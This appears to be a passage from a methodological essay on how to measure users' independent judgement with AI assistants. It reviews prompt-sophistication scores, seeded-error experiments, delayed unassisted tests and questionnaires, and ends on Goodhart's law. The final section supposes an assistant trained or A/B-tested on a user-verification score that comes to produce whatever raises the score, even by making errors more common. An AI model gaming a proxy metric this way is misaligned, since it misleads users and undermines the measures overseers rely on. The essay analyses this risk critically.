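Anthropic (2026) introduced a different scale in *Economic primitives*, the January report in its Economic Index series. It had Claude read a million conversations from one week in November 2025 and estimate how many years of education someone would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, Claude's replies. Prompts asking for help with software averaged about 13.8 years, and prompts about managing everyday life averaged a little over 9.

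The score describes the text, not the person who submits it. A teenager who pastes in a paragraph from a court judgment will get a higher score than a judge who asks for ideas for a child's birthday party.

Anthropic's report describes the score variously as a measure of skill, as the sophistication of users' prompts, and, in a chapter on productivity, as the core measure of task complexity. These qualities often differ, as when someone with little skill brings Claude a complex task because they can't do it themselves.

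Anthropic checked its new measures by comparing Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. It kept the measures it considered "directionally accurate", meaning that higher scores generally indicate more of what is being measured. It doesn't publish an agreement rate for the education score and warns that Claude may underestimate the years of education many tasks require.

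Anthropic also found that prompts about an occupation's work tended to score higher if more people in that occupation had degrees. This is good evidence that the scale tracks subject matter, since a text about contract law takes more schooling to follow than one about cleaning. It doesn't show that people who ask about contract law think harder about their questions.

In the report, the average scores for prompts and replies are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Anthropic takes this to suggest that how people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be. But correlations between averages can be far higher than those between individual conversations. Suppose each country has the same true average for prompts and replies, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 years across countries. Within each country, prompt and reply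 scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. With 1,000 conversations per country, the correlation would be 0.97 across country averages but 0.03 across individual conversations.

The real correlation within countries is surely higher than in this example, if only because a question and its answer are usually about the same subject. A technical subject would raise both scores even if Claude ignored the user's style. The direction of influence is also unclear, because a user who has read three technical replies may start to use their vocabulary. A researcher could test whether sophisticated prompts cause sophisticated replies by asking Claude the same question in plain and in technical language.

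### Labels for purpose

Typologies classify what a user is trying to do. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a scheme by Holstein and colleagues that automatically classifies prompting patterns along two dimensions. The first is whether the user is exploring or exploiting. Exploring generally means looking for new possibilities, and exploiting means using those already found. The second is whether the user's cognitive engagement is constructive or detrimental.

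Keeping the dimensions separate makes sense because exploration isn't always better. A designer who asks for twenty more logos may be avoiding a decision, while one who asks for a small change to the fourth may have thought hard about all of them. But the second dimension, whether a query is constructive or detrimental, is difficult to judge from a log because it can depend on what the user has already done. "Give me ten arguments against this policy" could be constructive if the user has already written down their own arguments, but detrimental if they were about to write them and asked the AI instead.

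Zahra and colleagues used eight categories. GPT-5 gave each of the 442 prompts one label, with these results.

| Category | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment description | 163 | 36.9% |
| General request for improvement | 97 | 22.0% |
| Reflection analysis | 63 | 14.3% |
| Higher-order thinking | 51 | 11.5% |
| Appreciation | 24 | 5.4% |
| Whether a method applies | 22 | 5.0% |
| Specific request for improvement | 14 | 3.2% |
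| Course description | 8 | 1.8% |

Two people independently labelled a random sample of 50 prompts, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5 matched the agreed label for 41 of the 50, or 82% (95% confidence interval: 69% to 91%). Always choosing the most common category would have matched about 37%. But if 11.5% of the sample were higher-order prompts, there were only about six of them, so the 82% is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises the category that matters most here. The main text also doesn't report how often the two human coders agreed, so it is unclear how much of the 18% mismatch is due to GPT-5 and how much to ambiguous prompts.

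The proportion of prompts in each category changed little over the seven assignments. The students also took a standard critical thinking test, the Watson–Glaser, at the start and end of the course, and none of its three scores changed significantly. These results are consistent with each other, but they are weak evidence that the labels track critical thinking. With only 14 students and widely varying scores, only a large change would have been significant, and Zahra and colleagues don't compare each student's prompts with that student's test results.

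### Open-ended grading

An analyst can also use a language model to rate how sophisticated a question is. Potts and Sudhof's fluency ratings are overall judgements of this kind. Unlike a formula, the model can use the context. It may detect that a four-word question contains a diagnosis, or that a long one repeats what the assistant has just said.

The disadvantage of having a model grade questions is that nobody knows exactly what raises the grade. Models are known to give higher scores to longer answers, and they may do the same with questions. To test this, an analyst can add a sentence or two of irrelevant background to each of a hundred prompts and have the model grade both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the grade partly measures length.

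Giving a classifier more detailed instructions won't necessarily bring its scores closer to human ratings. When Anthropic developed its Economic Index measures, it found that a simple classifier sometimes matched those ratings better than a complex one did. Its example was a measure of whether Claude had completed a task, so the finding may not apply to scoring the sophistication of questions.

There are few published figures on how well models and people agree for any of the scales that use a model's judgement. The 82% accuracy from Zahra and colleagues applies to eight categories of prompts from a single course, and it may not hold for grades from 1 to 10 or for estimated years of education.

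### Three prompts, two rankings

Suppose that three people send an assistant these prompts:

- "Critically evaluate the use of global variables in large programs." A student has pasted in an essay question without thinking about it.
- "Race on line 40?" An experienced programmer has spent an hour tracing an intermittent fault. She suspects a race condition, in which two parts of a program interfere with each other because of their timing.
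- "Why does this fail?" A beginner has seen an error message and tried one fix.

| Prompt | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Bloom level |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted essay question | 13.1 | Evaluate (5th of 6) |
| Expert's question | 0.7 | Remember (1st) |
| Beginner's question | −2.2 | Analyse (4th) |

The Bloom levels are judged from the wording alone. The expert asks the assistant to confirm a fact and the beginner asks it to find a cause, so the expert ranks below the beginner on the Bloom scale, despite ranking above him on the first scale. The student's pasted question ranks highest on both scales, although the student did the least thinking of the three.

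A model that estimated the years of education needed to understand a prompt would probably score the expert's higher, because a reader needs some training to know what a race is. An open-ended grader might score it higher still. Neither score would show whether she had worked on the problem for an hour or guessed, and the beginner's prompt might look exactly the same even if he had worked on it for an hour.

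Similar mismatches occurred in Zahra and colleagues' course. Of the 194 questions in the seven assignments, 74 were meant to make students reflect. Some students pasted in such questions, such as "why are z-scores important?", and left the thinking to ChatGPT. Another student, after asking about shorter versions of established tests, asked "can outliers affect a sample of 12 more than a sample of 1,000?" Both prompts look like higher-order questions, but only the second came from the student's own line of inquiry. Students who asked whether their answers were correct had at least written some answers. The course required students to think on their own before they used ChatGPT, but that thinking didn't have to appear in their prompts.

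Even a broad, original question may be a sign that the user is struggling. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues of students who used AI to debug machine-learning code. Students who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better. Those who didn't understand it asked more open-ended questions, followed the AI down unproductive paths and relied on it too much. A scale that rewards open-ended questions could therefore rank the students who didn't understand the problem above those who did.

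### What else changes the score

Schooling and language affect how people phrase the same question. "What causes thermal failure?" has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6.6, while "Why does the part break when it gets hot?" has a grade of −0.3. Someone who left school early or is writing in a second language is more likely to use the plainer version. An analyst who treats the gap of nearly seven grades as a difference in thinking will underrate that person.

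*Learning curves*, the Economic Index report published in March (Anthropic, 2026), notes, however, that use of Claude is sometimes more complex in less educated countries. It attributes this to the earliest users, who tend to have technical, high-value purposes and still make up much of the user base where few people have adopted Claude. A country's average score therefore depends partly on which of its residents use the assistant.

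Changes in what people use AI for can also shift the average. The education score for prompts fell from 12.2 years in November 2025 to 11.9 in February 2026. Meanwhile, coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because of student holidays and an influx of casual users. If coursework prompts score four years higher than personal ones, this shift alone would lower the overall score by 0.28 years (0.07 × 4), nearly the whole 0.3-year decline. Anthropic doesn't report that gap, but four years is slightly less than the gap between software and everyday life in the January report. The decline is therefore poor evidence that anyone's questions became simpler.

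Some users don't write their own prompts. They may paste a template from the web, ask one model to write a prompt for another, or click on a suggestion. *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (Cao, Shigyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning tool that offers four follow-up questions after an answer, based on Aristotle's account of the different ways to explain a thing. Such suggestions may well help people learn, but unless they are marked in the log, users will seem to have become more sophisticated as soon as a developer adds the feature.

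Experts can also write less when the assistant already has the context. An accountant who has uploaded three years of a client's records can type "same for the subsidiary", whereas a new user has to explain what they need. The first message in a conversation often contains the background for later ones, so scoring each message separately gives lower scores to people who build on what they have already said. Memory of earlier conversations, which Anthropic added to Claude in 2025, could shorten everyone's prompts without any change in how people think.

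How the assistant writes also affects the score. Zahra and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often ended its replies with a yes-or-no question, such as "Does that make sense?" Students tended to give a short yes and move on. Those answers would score close to zero on any scale, but ChatGPT's questions were partly responsible for them. Zahra and colleagues are considering instructing it to ask open-ended questions instead, which would probably raise the same students' scores.

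### Evidence for the measure

Despite these problems, there is evidence that the quality of people's questions can reveal something about what they know. In the classic study, *Question Asking During Tutoring* (1994), Arthur Graesser and Natalie Person analysed tutoring sessions on research methods and algebra. They classified each question by its content, how clearly the student specified what they wanted to know, and what had led them to ask. Students who asked better questions had higher achievement, but only after they had some experience of tutoring. The number of questions they asked was not correlated with achievement.

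This correlation doesn't show whether good questions helped students learn or whether students who knew more could ask better questions. Either explanation would make good questions a sign of understanding, so the difference hardly matters for a proxy. But question quality is harder to interpret in logs from a general-purpose assistant, where users ask about many subjects and can paste in questions they didn't write. The students in each set of sessions were working on the same subject, and they asked a human tutor their questions in conversation, so they had little opportunity to paste in someone else's.

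More recently, Cao and colleagues gave 26 adults who knew nothing about blockchain technology an article about non-fungible tokens, a type of digital ownership record, and an AI chatbot that answered questions only about the article. When participants felt they understood the article, they took a ten-point quiz. The researchers classified the queries by subject and strategy and interviewed the participants about how they had learned. They then sorted the participants into four groups according to how actively they used the chatbot and how reflective they were.

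| Group | Description | People | Average query count | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Active and reflective | 8 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Validation-seeking | Active, less reflective | 6 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| Content-focused | Less active, reflective | 6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Receptive | Less active, less reflective | 6 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

(The query counts come from the paper's record of each participant. They add up to 256, although the paper gives a total of 179 queries, perhaps because some queries counted under more than one type.)

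The proactive participants asked about many things, including applications and consequences, and rephrased their questions to get more specific answers. Their high scores support the idea that good questions are associated with understanding. The validation-seeking participants asked nearly as many questions but scored two points lower, about the same as the content-focused participants, who asked far fewer.

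Unlike Graesser and Person's students, these participants tended to score higher if they asked more questions. Across all 26, the correlation between query count and quiz score is 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.74. The people who asked the most also tended to ask the most varied questions, so the effects of quantity and quality are hard to separate.

Individual types of question were less informative. One participant scored 8 out of 10 even though six of their nine queries were requests for summaries, which most scales would rate as unsophisticated. The validation-seeking participants had middling scores, although they often put their own hypotheses to the chatbot, which sounds like independent thinking. One of them said that presenting a hypothesis and getting clear feedback was more straightforward than trying to piece together large new concepts.

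An important limitation of the study, as evidence for a score based on logs, is that Cao and colleagues judged reflectiveness largely from the interviews. They acknowledge that the record of queries only partly captures it. An analyst with only the logs could easily have separated active users from inactive ones, but would have found it much harder to pick out the reflective ones. Cao and colleagues also list quiz performance among the characteristics of the groups. If the analysts knew the scores when they sorted people, the differences between the groups may be exaggerated.

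### Following one person over time

Comparing a person's questions with their own earlier ones avoids some of these difficulties, because their schooling and first language stay largely the same. It is also better than comparing new users with long-standing ones. In Anthropic's March report, the education score of prompts was almost one year higher for each additional year since the user had signed up. Some of this may be learning, but Anthropic points out that early adopters may have been different from the start and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data.

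Departures alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose half of new users write prompts that average 10.5 years and the other half write prompts that average 13.5, for an overall average of 12. If 80% of the first half leave within a year and everyone else stays, the average rises to 13, even though nobody's prompts have changed.

The tasks also have to be comparable. Anthropic matched tasks for another measure, Claude's own assessment of whether a conversation had succeeded. Conversations by people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow type of task, and was about 4 with further controls for factors such as country and model. This still compared different people, and the report doesn't give a matched figure for the education score.

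Matching tasks also makes it easier to distinguish real change from noise. Suppose the scores of one person's prompts have a standard deviation of 3 years, mostly because the subjects vary. To measure a change in the average score to within one year, with 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 70 prompts from each of the two periods being compared. If comparing similar tasks halves the standard deviation, about 18 from each would be enough.

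Comparing a person's earlier and later prompts is most informative if the person wrote the prompts themselves, the assistant had the same background information both times, and the same version of the same model graded everything. Anthropic has found that different models can label conversations differently, though it describes the effects as modest. The order of the prompts should also be hidden from the grader, since it might otherwise score the later ones higher.

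An analyst also has to decide in advance what would count as improvement. As a trainee programmer gains experience, her questions about crashes might change from "Can you explain step by step what is happening in this code and why it stops working?" to "Race on line 40?" The Flesch–Kincaid grade of her questions would fall from 5.6 to 0.7, and their Bloom level might fall too. The change is a good sign if she now finds the likely cause before she asks. To detect that, a grader would have to check something more specific than sophistication, such as whether the question names a possible cause and whether that cause fits the code.

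## Testing the proxies against what users can do

To test whether a conversation score tracks people's judgement, an analyst measures both the score and a criterion from outside the conversation in the same people. The analyst then checks whether the score still predicts the criterion for new people and new tasks.

To find out whether people who verify more also catch more errors, an analyst could record how often 300 people check an assistant's answers, then test how many errors each of them finds. If the correlation is 0.5 and both measures are normally distributed, someone who verifies more often than the median has a 67% chance of scoring above the median on the test. If the correlation is 0.25, the chance is 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected with no correlation.

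Testing the proxies on new people guards against correlations that arose by chance. If an analyst tries 20 separate measures that have nothing to do with catching errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a statistically significant correlation with it. Testing the proxies on new tasks guards against assuming that one that works for one task will work for others. A habit that distinguishes careful users when they plan a trip may not do so when they write code.

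Each criterion has a different drawback. Planting errors in an assistant's answers directly measures whether people catch them, but it misleads people. Testing people without the AI does them no harm, but it requires them to return days or weeks later. Questionnaires take a few minutes but record only what people say about themselves.

### Planted errors

A seeded error is a mistake that a researcher places in AI output to see whether users catch it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used seeded errors to look for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard activity. In the study, 77 people from two universities did three kinds of task with a GPT-4 chatbot, which had instructions to defend its errors if anyone asked about them.

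| Task | What the researchers planted | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with plausible reasons | How much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that ended up in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that ended up in the plan |

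The summary and trip scores count only the wrong information that people accepted. Someone who ignored the chatbot and wrote the summary alone would get a perfect score. Two participants with low overreliance said they had mostly written it themselves. They may have judged the chatbot well or just used it less. To tell these apart, the researchers would also need to have measured how often people rejected the chatbot's correct statements.

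The ranking score has a different problem. One person's ranking might be off by an average of three places per item alone and five with the chatbot, while another's is off by five both times. Before Liu and colleagues' rescaling, the first person would score 2 and the second would score 0. The second person would not appear to over-rely on the chatbot, even if they had copied its entire ranking.

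A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses, producing 60 to 70 usable logs per task. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and trained neural networks to summarise each window as a list of numbers. An algorithm then grouped similar windows into 154 clusters. The researchers labelled each window with its user's overreliance score for the whole task.

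The researchers kept a cluster only if its overreliance scores did not differ significantly between the data used to form the clusters and data they had held back, and if the two averages were within 0.15 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 54 clusters they kept, 18 had significantly higher or lower overreliance than the rest of the data.

Overlapping windows weaken these checks. The 60-second windows start one second apart, so neighbouring windows share 59 seconds. If windows from one person fell on both sides of the split, their scores would match automatically. Liu and colleagues held out participants when they validated the neural networks, but they don't describe how they divided the windows for the cluster checks. Treating overlapping windows as separate observations also makes the differences in the 18 clusters look more certain than they are.

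From these clusters, they identified five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, without editing them | Trip | High |
| Reading the task page before doing anything else | Summary, trip | Low |
| Going back to the chatbot for each item | Ranking | High |
| Scrolling quickly to a prominent part of the page and pasting a long passage, instead of making small edits | Summary | High |
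| Pausing, then writing and rewriting a question to the chatbot | Ranking | High |

None of the patterns appeared in all three tasks, so there is little evidence yet that any of them is a general sign of overreliance. The pasting patterns also overlap with the overreliance score, because a person who pastes a paragraph with a false admission price into their plan has already raised their score. Counting pastes might still help a developer decide when to show a warning, but it does little to explain why people accepted the error. Reading the task first is a more interesting pattern because it doesn't directly affect the score.

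The last pattern is a serious problem for anyone who counts checks and corrections. The nine people who showed it hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then adopted its answer anyway. One reported discussing their disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". The pattern appeared in clusters with high overreliance but never in those with low overreliance. These users' questions included "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" Biswas and Lin's scheme would count the first as checking and probably the second as challenging, so a log analyst would have treated them as signs of independence.

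Nine people in one task can't show that questioning an assistant usually goes with overreliance. Liu and colleagues suggest that these users sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. However, the ranking task didn't allow outside information, so users with doubts could only trust themselves or ask a chatbot instructed to defend a false ranking. Other assistants might have changed their answers, as most of the models in Basta and colleagues' experiment usually did when a user was right.

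The researchers acknowledge that the 15-minute limit may also have led careful people to use quick methods. They say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so nobody yet knows how well these patterns would identify overreliant users in a new group.

### Planting errors outside the laboratory

Liu and colleagues' tasks were low-risk, and participants did not have to use the false prices for a real trip to Copenhagen. But a company that planted errors in its answers to customers would be giving false information to people who might act on it.

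The number of planted errors needed depends on whether the company wants to measure users as a group or individually. If it planted one error for each of 1,000 users, it could estimate their average hit rate to within about three percentage points. But if users caught 45% of the errors, 550 people would accept false information. Measuring one person's hit rate to within ten points would take about 100 errors. At one planted error per 100 answers, that person would have to receive 10,000 answers.

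The company could prevent most of the harm by correcting each error immediately. But users would then learn that the assistant sometimes misleads them on purpose, and they might doubt its correct answers too. If the company asked for consent first, users would know that some answers were false and would probably check more than usual. The result would be closer to their best performance than to their everyday habits.

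Planting errors also gives users more reason to check answers. If an assistant gets 3% of answers wrong and the company adds errors to another 1%, users face a third more errors.

Sensible users have the least reason to look for trivial errors, such as the wrong year for a painting. A test that plants only these errors to be safe could therefore make people look careless even if they check a dose of medicine every time.

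A company with a live product has two better options. It can grade a sample of ordinary answers and see how users responded to the mistakes the assistant made on its own. This misleads nobody further, but it takes a lot of grading. Alternatively, the company can plant errors in training exercises that people have agreed to do. It can then control how hard the errors are to spot, and it can correct them afterwards.

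### Testing people without the assistant

People took Shen and Tamkin's quiz unassisted, immediately after a programming task. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed people for four weeks to see whether discussing news with a chatbot taught them to recognise fakes.

Of the 105 adults recruited in the United States and United Kingdom, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67. Participants attended sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they first judged alone whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake. They then discussed each pair with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and was instructed to persuade them of the right answer. After judging the pairs again, they judged new ones without help.

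With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points (22.4 in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4). But participants did not get better at judging news by themselves. Their unassisted accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the week 4 session than at the start of week 0 (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). If the items were equally hard in both weeks, an improvement of more than about two points is unlikely. The interval also includes zero, so it doesn't show that people lost skill between sessions.

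Unassisted accuracy immediately *after* using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have become briefly dependent on the chatbot or may have been tired. The decline was 8.5 points larger than the decline in accuracy before using the chatbot, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 12 points if the two estimates are independent. The data therefore don't establish that accuracy after use fell more than accuracy before use.

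The researchers acknowledge that the study also had no group that judged the same news without AI. Such a group might have got worse too, perhaps because people lost interest or because the later fakes were harder. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a month of occasional conversations with this chatbot didn't teach people much, but weak evidence that the conversations harmed them.

The study also couldn't test whether people can recognise bad advice, because the researchers had removed the six news items that their system classified wrongly. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%. People who believed everything the chatbot told them would have done even better, so these results aren't evidence that participants judged well when to rely on it.

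The researchers also analysed the conversations, which allows a rough comparison between log measures and unassisted skill. They counted phrases that suggested questioning the AI, such as "are you sure" and "how do you know", and phrases that suggested independent thinking, such as "I think" and "maybe". The independent-thinking measure stayed near 7%. The questioning measure rose from 12.8% in week 0 to 17.7% in week 2, then fell to 15.6% in week 4. By this count, people questioned the chatbot slightly more at the end than at the beginning, although their unassisted accuracy was lower. Agreement rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, so the counts only partly support the shift from active questioning to passive agreement that Rani and colleagues describe.

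The phrase lists don't always separate independent thinking from agreement, since "I think you're right" contains a phrase from each list. Comparing group averages over three sessions also can't show whether the individuals who asked more questions were the ones who kept their skill.

When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but this doesn't establish that designers should add such questions. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations, which the questions in that session could not have caused. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people who were wrong and to reinforce the views of people who were right, so it may have asked more questions of those who already did well. The researchers compared 21 conversation strategies with several measures of accuracy,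 so some of the significant correlations may also be due to chance.

### The Epistemic Transfer Effect

Rani and colleagues' study lacked a comparison with people who had practised in some other way. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol for making that comparison for tools that help people judge whether claims are true. The protocol randomly assigns people to one of four kinds of practice.

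| Practice | What people do |
|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | See the AI's verdict and explanation before making a judgement |
| Evidence-first AI | See evidence and make a judgement, then see the verdict and explanation |
| Active practice | Judge similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Do something unrelated for the same length of time |

After a delay of, for example, 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without the AI. The claims have to be new because otherwise people might only be remembering answers. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) of a kind of practice is

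ETE = average delayed score after that practice − average delayed score after the comparison activity.

A second quantity, the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), measures how much the tool helps at the moment of use. Soon after practising, people judge some claims with the tool and others without it, in an order set by chance:

TRC = average score with the tool − average score without it.

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people score 70% on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no additional practice. The TRC is 20 points. The ETE is 70 − 70 = 0 compared with active practice, and 70 − 60 = 10 compared with no additional practice. The AI users learned something, but no more than they would have by doing the work themselves. Trattner calls the combination of a helpful tool and an ETE of about zero "verification on loan". Whether the term applies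 depends on the comparison, so in this example it applies relative to active practice but not relative to no additional practice.

A large TRC isn't a sign of lost skill. If people score 90% with a tool and 70% without it, the TRC is 20 points. If a better model raises the assisted score to 95%, the TRC rises to 25 points, even though people are still just as capable on their own.

The difference between two groups may be too uncertain to interpret, and Trattner insists that a non-significant difference is not evidence that the groups are equal. Researchers should decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, such as five percentage points, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval falls within that range. If delayed scores have a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, a study needs about 155 returning participants per group, or 620 across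 four groups, to have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal groups are within five points of each other.

No one seems to have carried out the full protocol yet, but Trattner reports some results from a study of health claims. In the study, 552 American adults practised on ten claims with answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or sources alone. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims using evidence cards but no AI. The evidence-first group had 0.79 times the answer-first group's odds of a right answer (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). If the answer-first group got 65% right, the evidence-first group would have got 59.5% right, with a plausible range from 54% to 65%.

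The design that made people judge first produced no detectable benefit and may have done slightly worse. The study can't show whether either group learned anything, because it had no group without practice. It doesn't give a proper TRC either. Accuracy was 88.6% with the tool and 69.2% without it in the answer-first group, and 92.1% and 64.3% in the evidence-first group. But everyone had the tool for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness could account for some of the gap. Trattner uses these results to illustrate what the method requires and says they don't validate the framework.

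An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Trattner cites, suggests that a tool's design can affect what people learn. High-school students given unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice than students who had no AI, but scored lower when they later worked unassisted. A version of the tool that guided students largely avoided this harm.

The ETE describes a tool relative to a particular comparison. An individual has no ETE to correlate with their verification rate, because nobody can take the delayed test both as someone who practised with AI and as someone who practised without it. Researchers could instead use individuals' delayed test scores. They could record how often people who practised with AI checked and corrected its answers, and see whether those counts predicted their delayed scores after adjusting for starting ability. This would test the proxies directly,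 and the same experiment would show whether the tool helped or harmed people on average.

### Asking people about their habits

Questionnaires are far cheaper than either kind of test. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item scale in six studies with a total of 1,341 participants. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The items form three factors:

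- verification, with five items such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable";
- motivation to understand AI, with four items such as "I try to understand why AI gives different answers";
- reflection on responsible AI, with four items about matters such as ethics and the environment.

The scale is fairly reliable. Its internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to different items agree, was between 0.88 and 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. When people took the questionnaire again, their two scores correlated at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. Scores were unrelated to a measure of how much people try to make a good impression, which is reassuring because people may exaggerate their virtues. They were also unrelated to performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Lau and colleagues had expected a link, but point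 out that many people have seen the problems before.

Their sixth study compared people's scores on the scale with what they did. The 191 participants read 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false, and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Some statements came with a link to a relevant page, and others had a broken link, an irrelevant link or no link.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Variation the scale explained |
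|---|---|---|
| How much people verified | Self-report | 2% |
| Number of verification methods | Self-report | 3% |
| Accuracy in judging the statements | Test | 6% |
| Depth of reflection about AI | Self-report | 9% |
| Depth of reflection about AI | Language model's rating of a short essay | 3% |

The link to accuracy is the most relevant here. The questionnaire score explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Someone with an above-median score would therefore have about a 58% chance of above-median accuracy. This might be useful for comparing large groups, but it is far too weak to judge one person. The link to verification is even weaker, although both measures were self-reports. The study didn't use records of what people clicked or searched for, so it doesn't show whether people who say they verify AI content actually do.

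Part of the link to accuracy may also come from people's willingness to guess. Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so someone who knew eight of the 12 answers would score 67% by marking the rest as unsure, but 83% on average by guessing. The scale predicted accuracy best for statements without a relevant link, where the researchers report that high scorers were less likely to answer "unsure". Some high scorers may have searched elsewhere and found the answer. But when a link is broken and there is no time to look further, "unsure" may be the best judgement.

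A strong correlation between this scale and a log-based verification rate would therefore show only that people who say they check more also do more of the checking that appears in logs. Finding out whether any of these people judge well would still require a test.

### When the tool is always at hand

One objection to unassisted tests is that people may not need to answer questions alone if an assistant will always be available. Trattner partly agrees, noting that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. Trattner thinks later unassisted performance matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, could learn the skill involved, will face similar tasks without comparable help, and could suffer serious consequences from errors.

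AI help is sometimes less available than people expect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Trattner cites, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall, so it doesn't prove that AI eroded the doctors' skills. But the study does show that doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI after their centres had introduced it.

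Even if an AI assistant is almost always available, people may need some of the knowledge they would use without it to notice when it is wrong. Suppose a user has an assistant for 99% of her questions, and it gets 5% of those wrong. If her unassisted accuracy falls by ten percentage points, she will make one extra mistake per 1,000 questions when the assistant is unavailable. But if losing knowledge also lowers her chance of catching the assistant's errors from 45% to 25%, she will accept about ten more wrong answers per 1,000 questions while using it.

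The objection therefore depends on whether losing unassisted skill makes people worse at catching the assistant's errors. It probably doesn't for some skills. A driver who can't read a map can still notice that a navigation app has sent her into a field. The link seems likely for other skills, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed that people who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies, which is consistent with it. Researchers could test the link by giving the same people both a delayed unassisted test and a set of planted errors to catch. If the two results were unrelated for some kind of task, an unassisted test would be the wrong criterion for that task, at least for people who can count on having the tool.

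An unassisted test can also remove only the AI and let people keep web search or source documents. Working with those resources is closer to what most people would do if their assistant stopped working. Trattner's protocol allows this but requires researchers to state what people may use.

### What each criterion can measure

These methods reveal little about whether people keep control over their own judgements. The woman who sent the misleading comment about the forest might do well on an unassisted test and be good at spotting false facts. In a more suitable test, researchers would first ask people for their position, then have an assistant draft a statement that subtly changes it, and see whether they notice before approving the draft. This is a form of planted error, but it is defined by what the person believes rather than by what is true.

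| Meaning of independence | Planted errors | Delayed test without AI | Critical-thinking questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI less | Not measured, though people who ignore the AI can score well | Not measured | Not measured; frequent AI users scored somewhat *higher* |
| Relying on AI only when it deserves it | Measured directly, if researchers also record how people treat right answers | Measured indirectly, if the skill helps people notice errors | Weak evidence (a correlation of about 0.25 with fact-checking accuracy) |
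| Keeping the ability to do without AI | Measured indirectly | Measured directly, for the tasks and delay tested | Not measured |
| Keeping control over one's judgements | Measured only if the error misstates the person's own view | Not measured | Covers reflection on AI's effects, but not whether a judgement is the person's own |

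## What happens when the metric becomes a target

A score that predicts people's judgement well in a study can stop doing so once somebody tries to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Suppose users who check more answers also catch more errors. A developer might then prefer whichever version of its assistant gets users to check the most. But some ways of getting users to check more don't help them catch errors, and others make errors more common.

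### How a score comes to change behaviour

Product experiments, often called A/B tests, are probably the easiest way for a metric to become a target. A developer gives two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen groups of users, compares a score such as the verification rate, and releases the version that scores better. A version can win even if nobody designed it to raise the score. For example, if a less direct writing style happens to make users check answers more often, the developer may keep it without knowing why it won.

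Training can do the same thing in many small steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, in reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the developer updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. If one signal were whether the user checked the answer, the model would gradually produce more of whatever had led users to check.

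A developer can also use a score to decide when to slow a user down. Ibrahim and colleagues list extra clicks and disclaimers at critical decision points as ways to reduce overreliance. A rule might impose a ten-second wait on anyone who has accepted 20 answers in a row. Users who work out the rule can avoid the wait by typing "are you sure?" after every 20th answer, which gives them a verification rate of 5% even if they check nothing.

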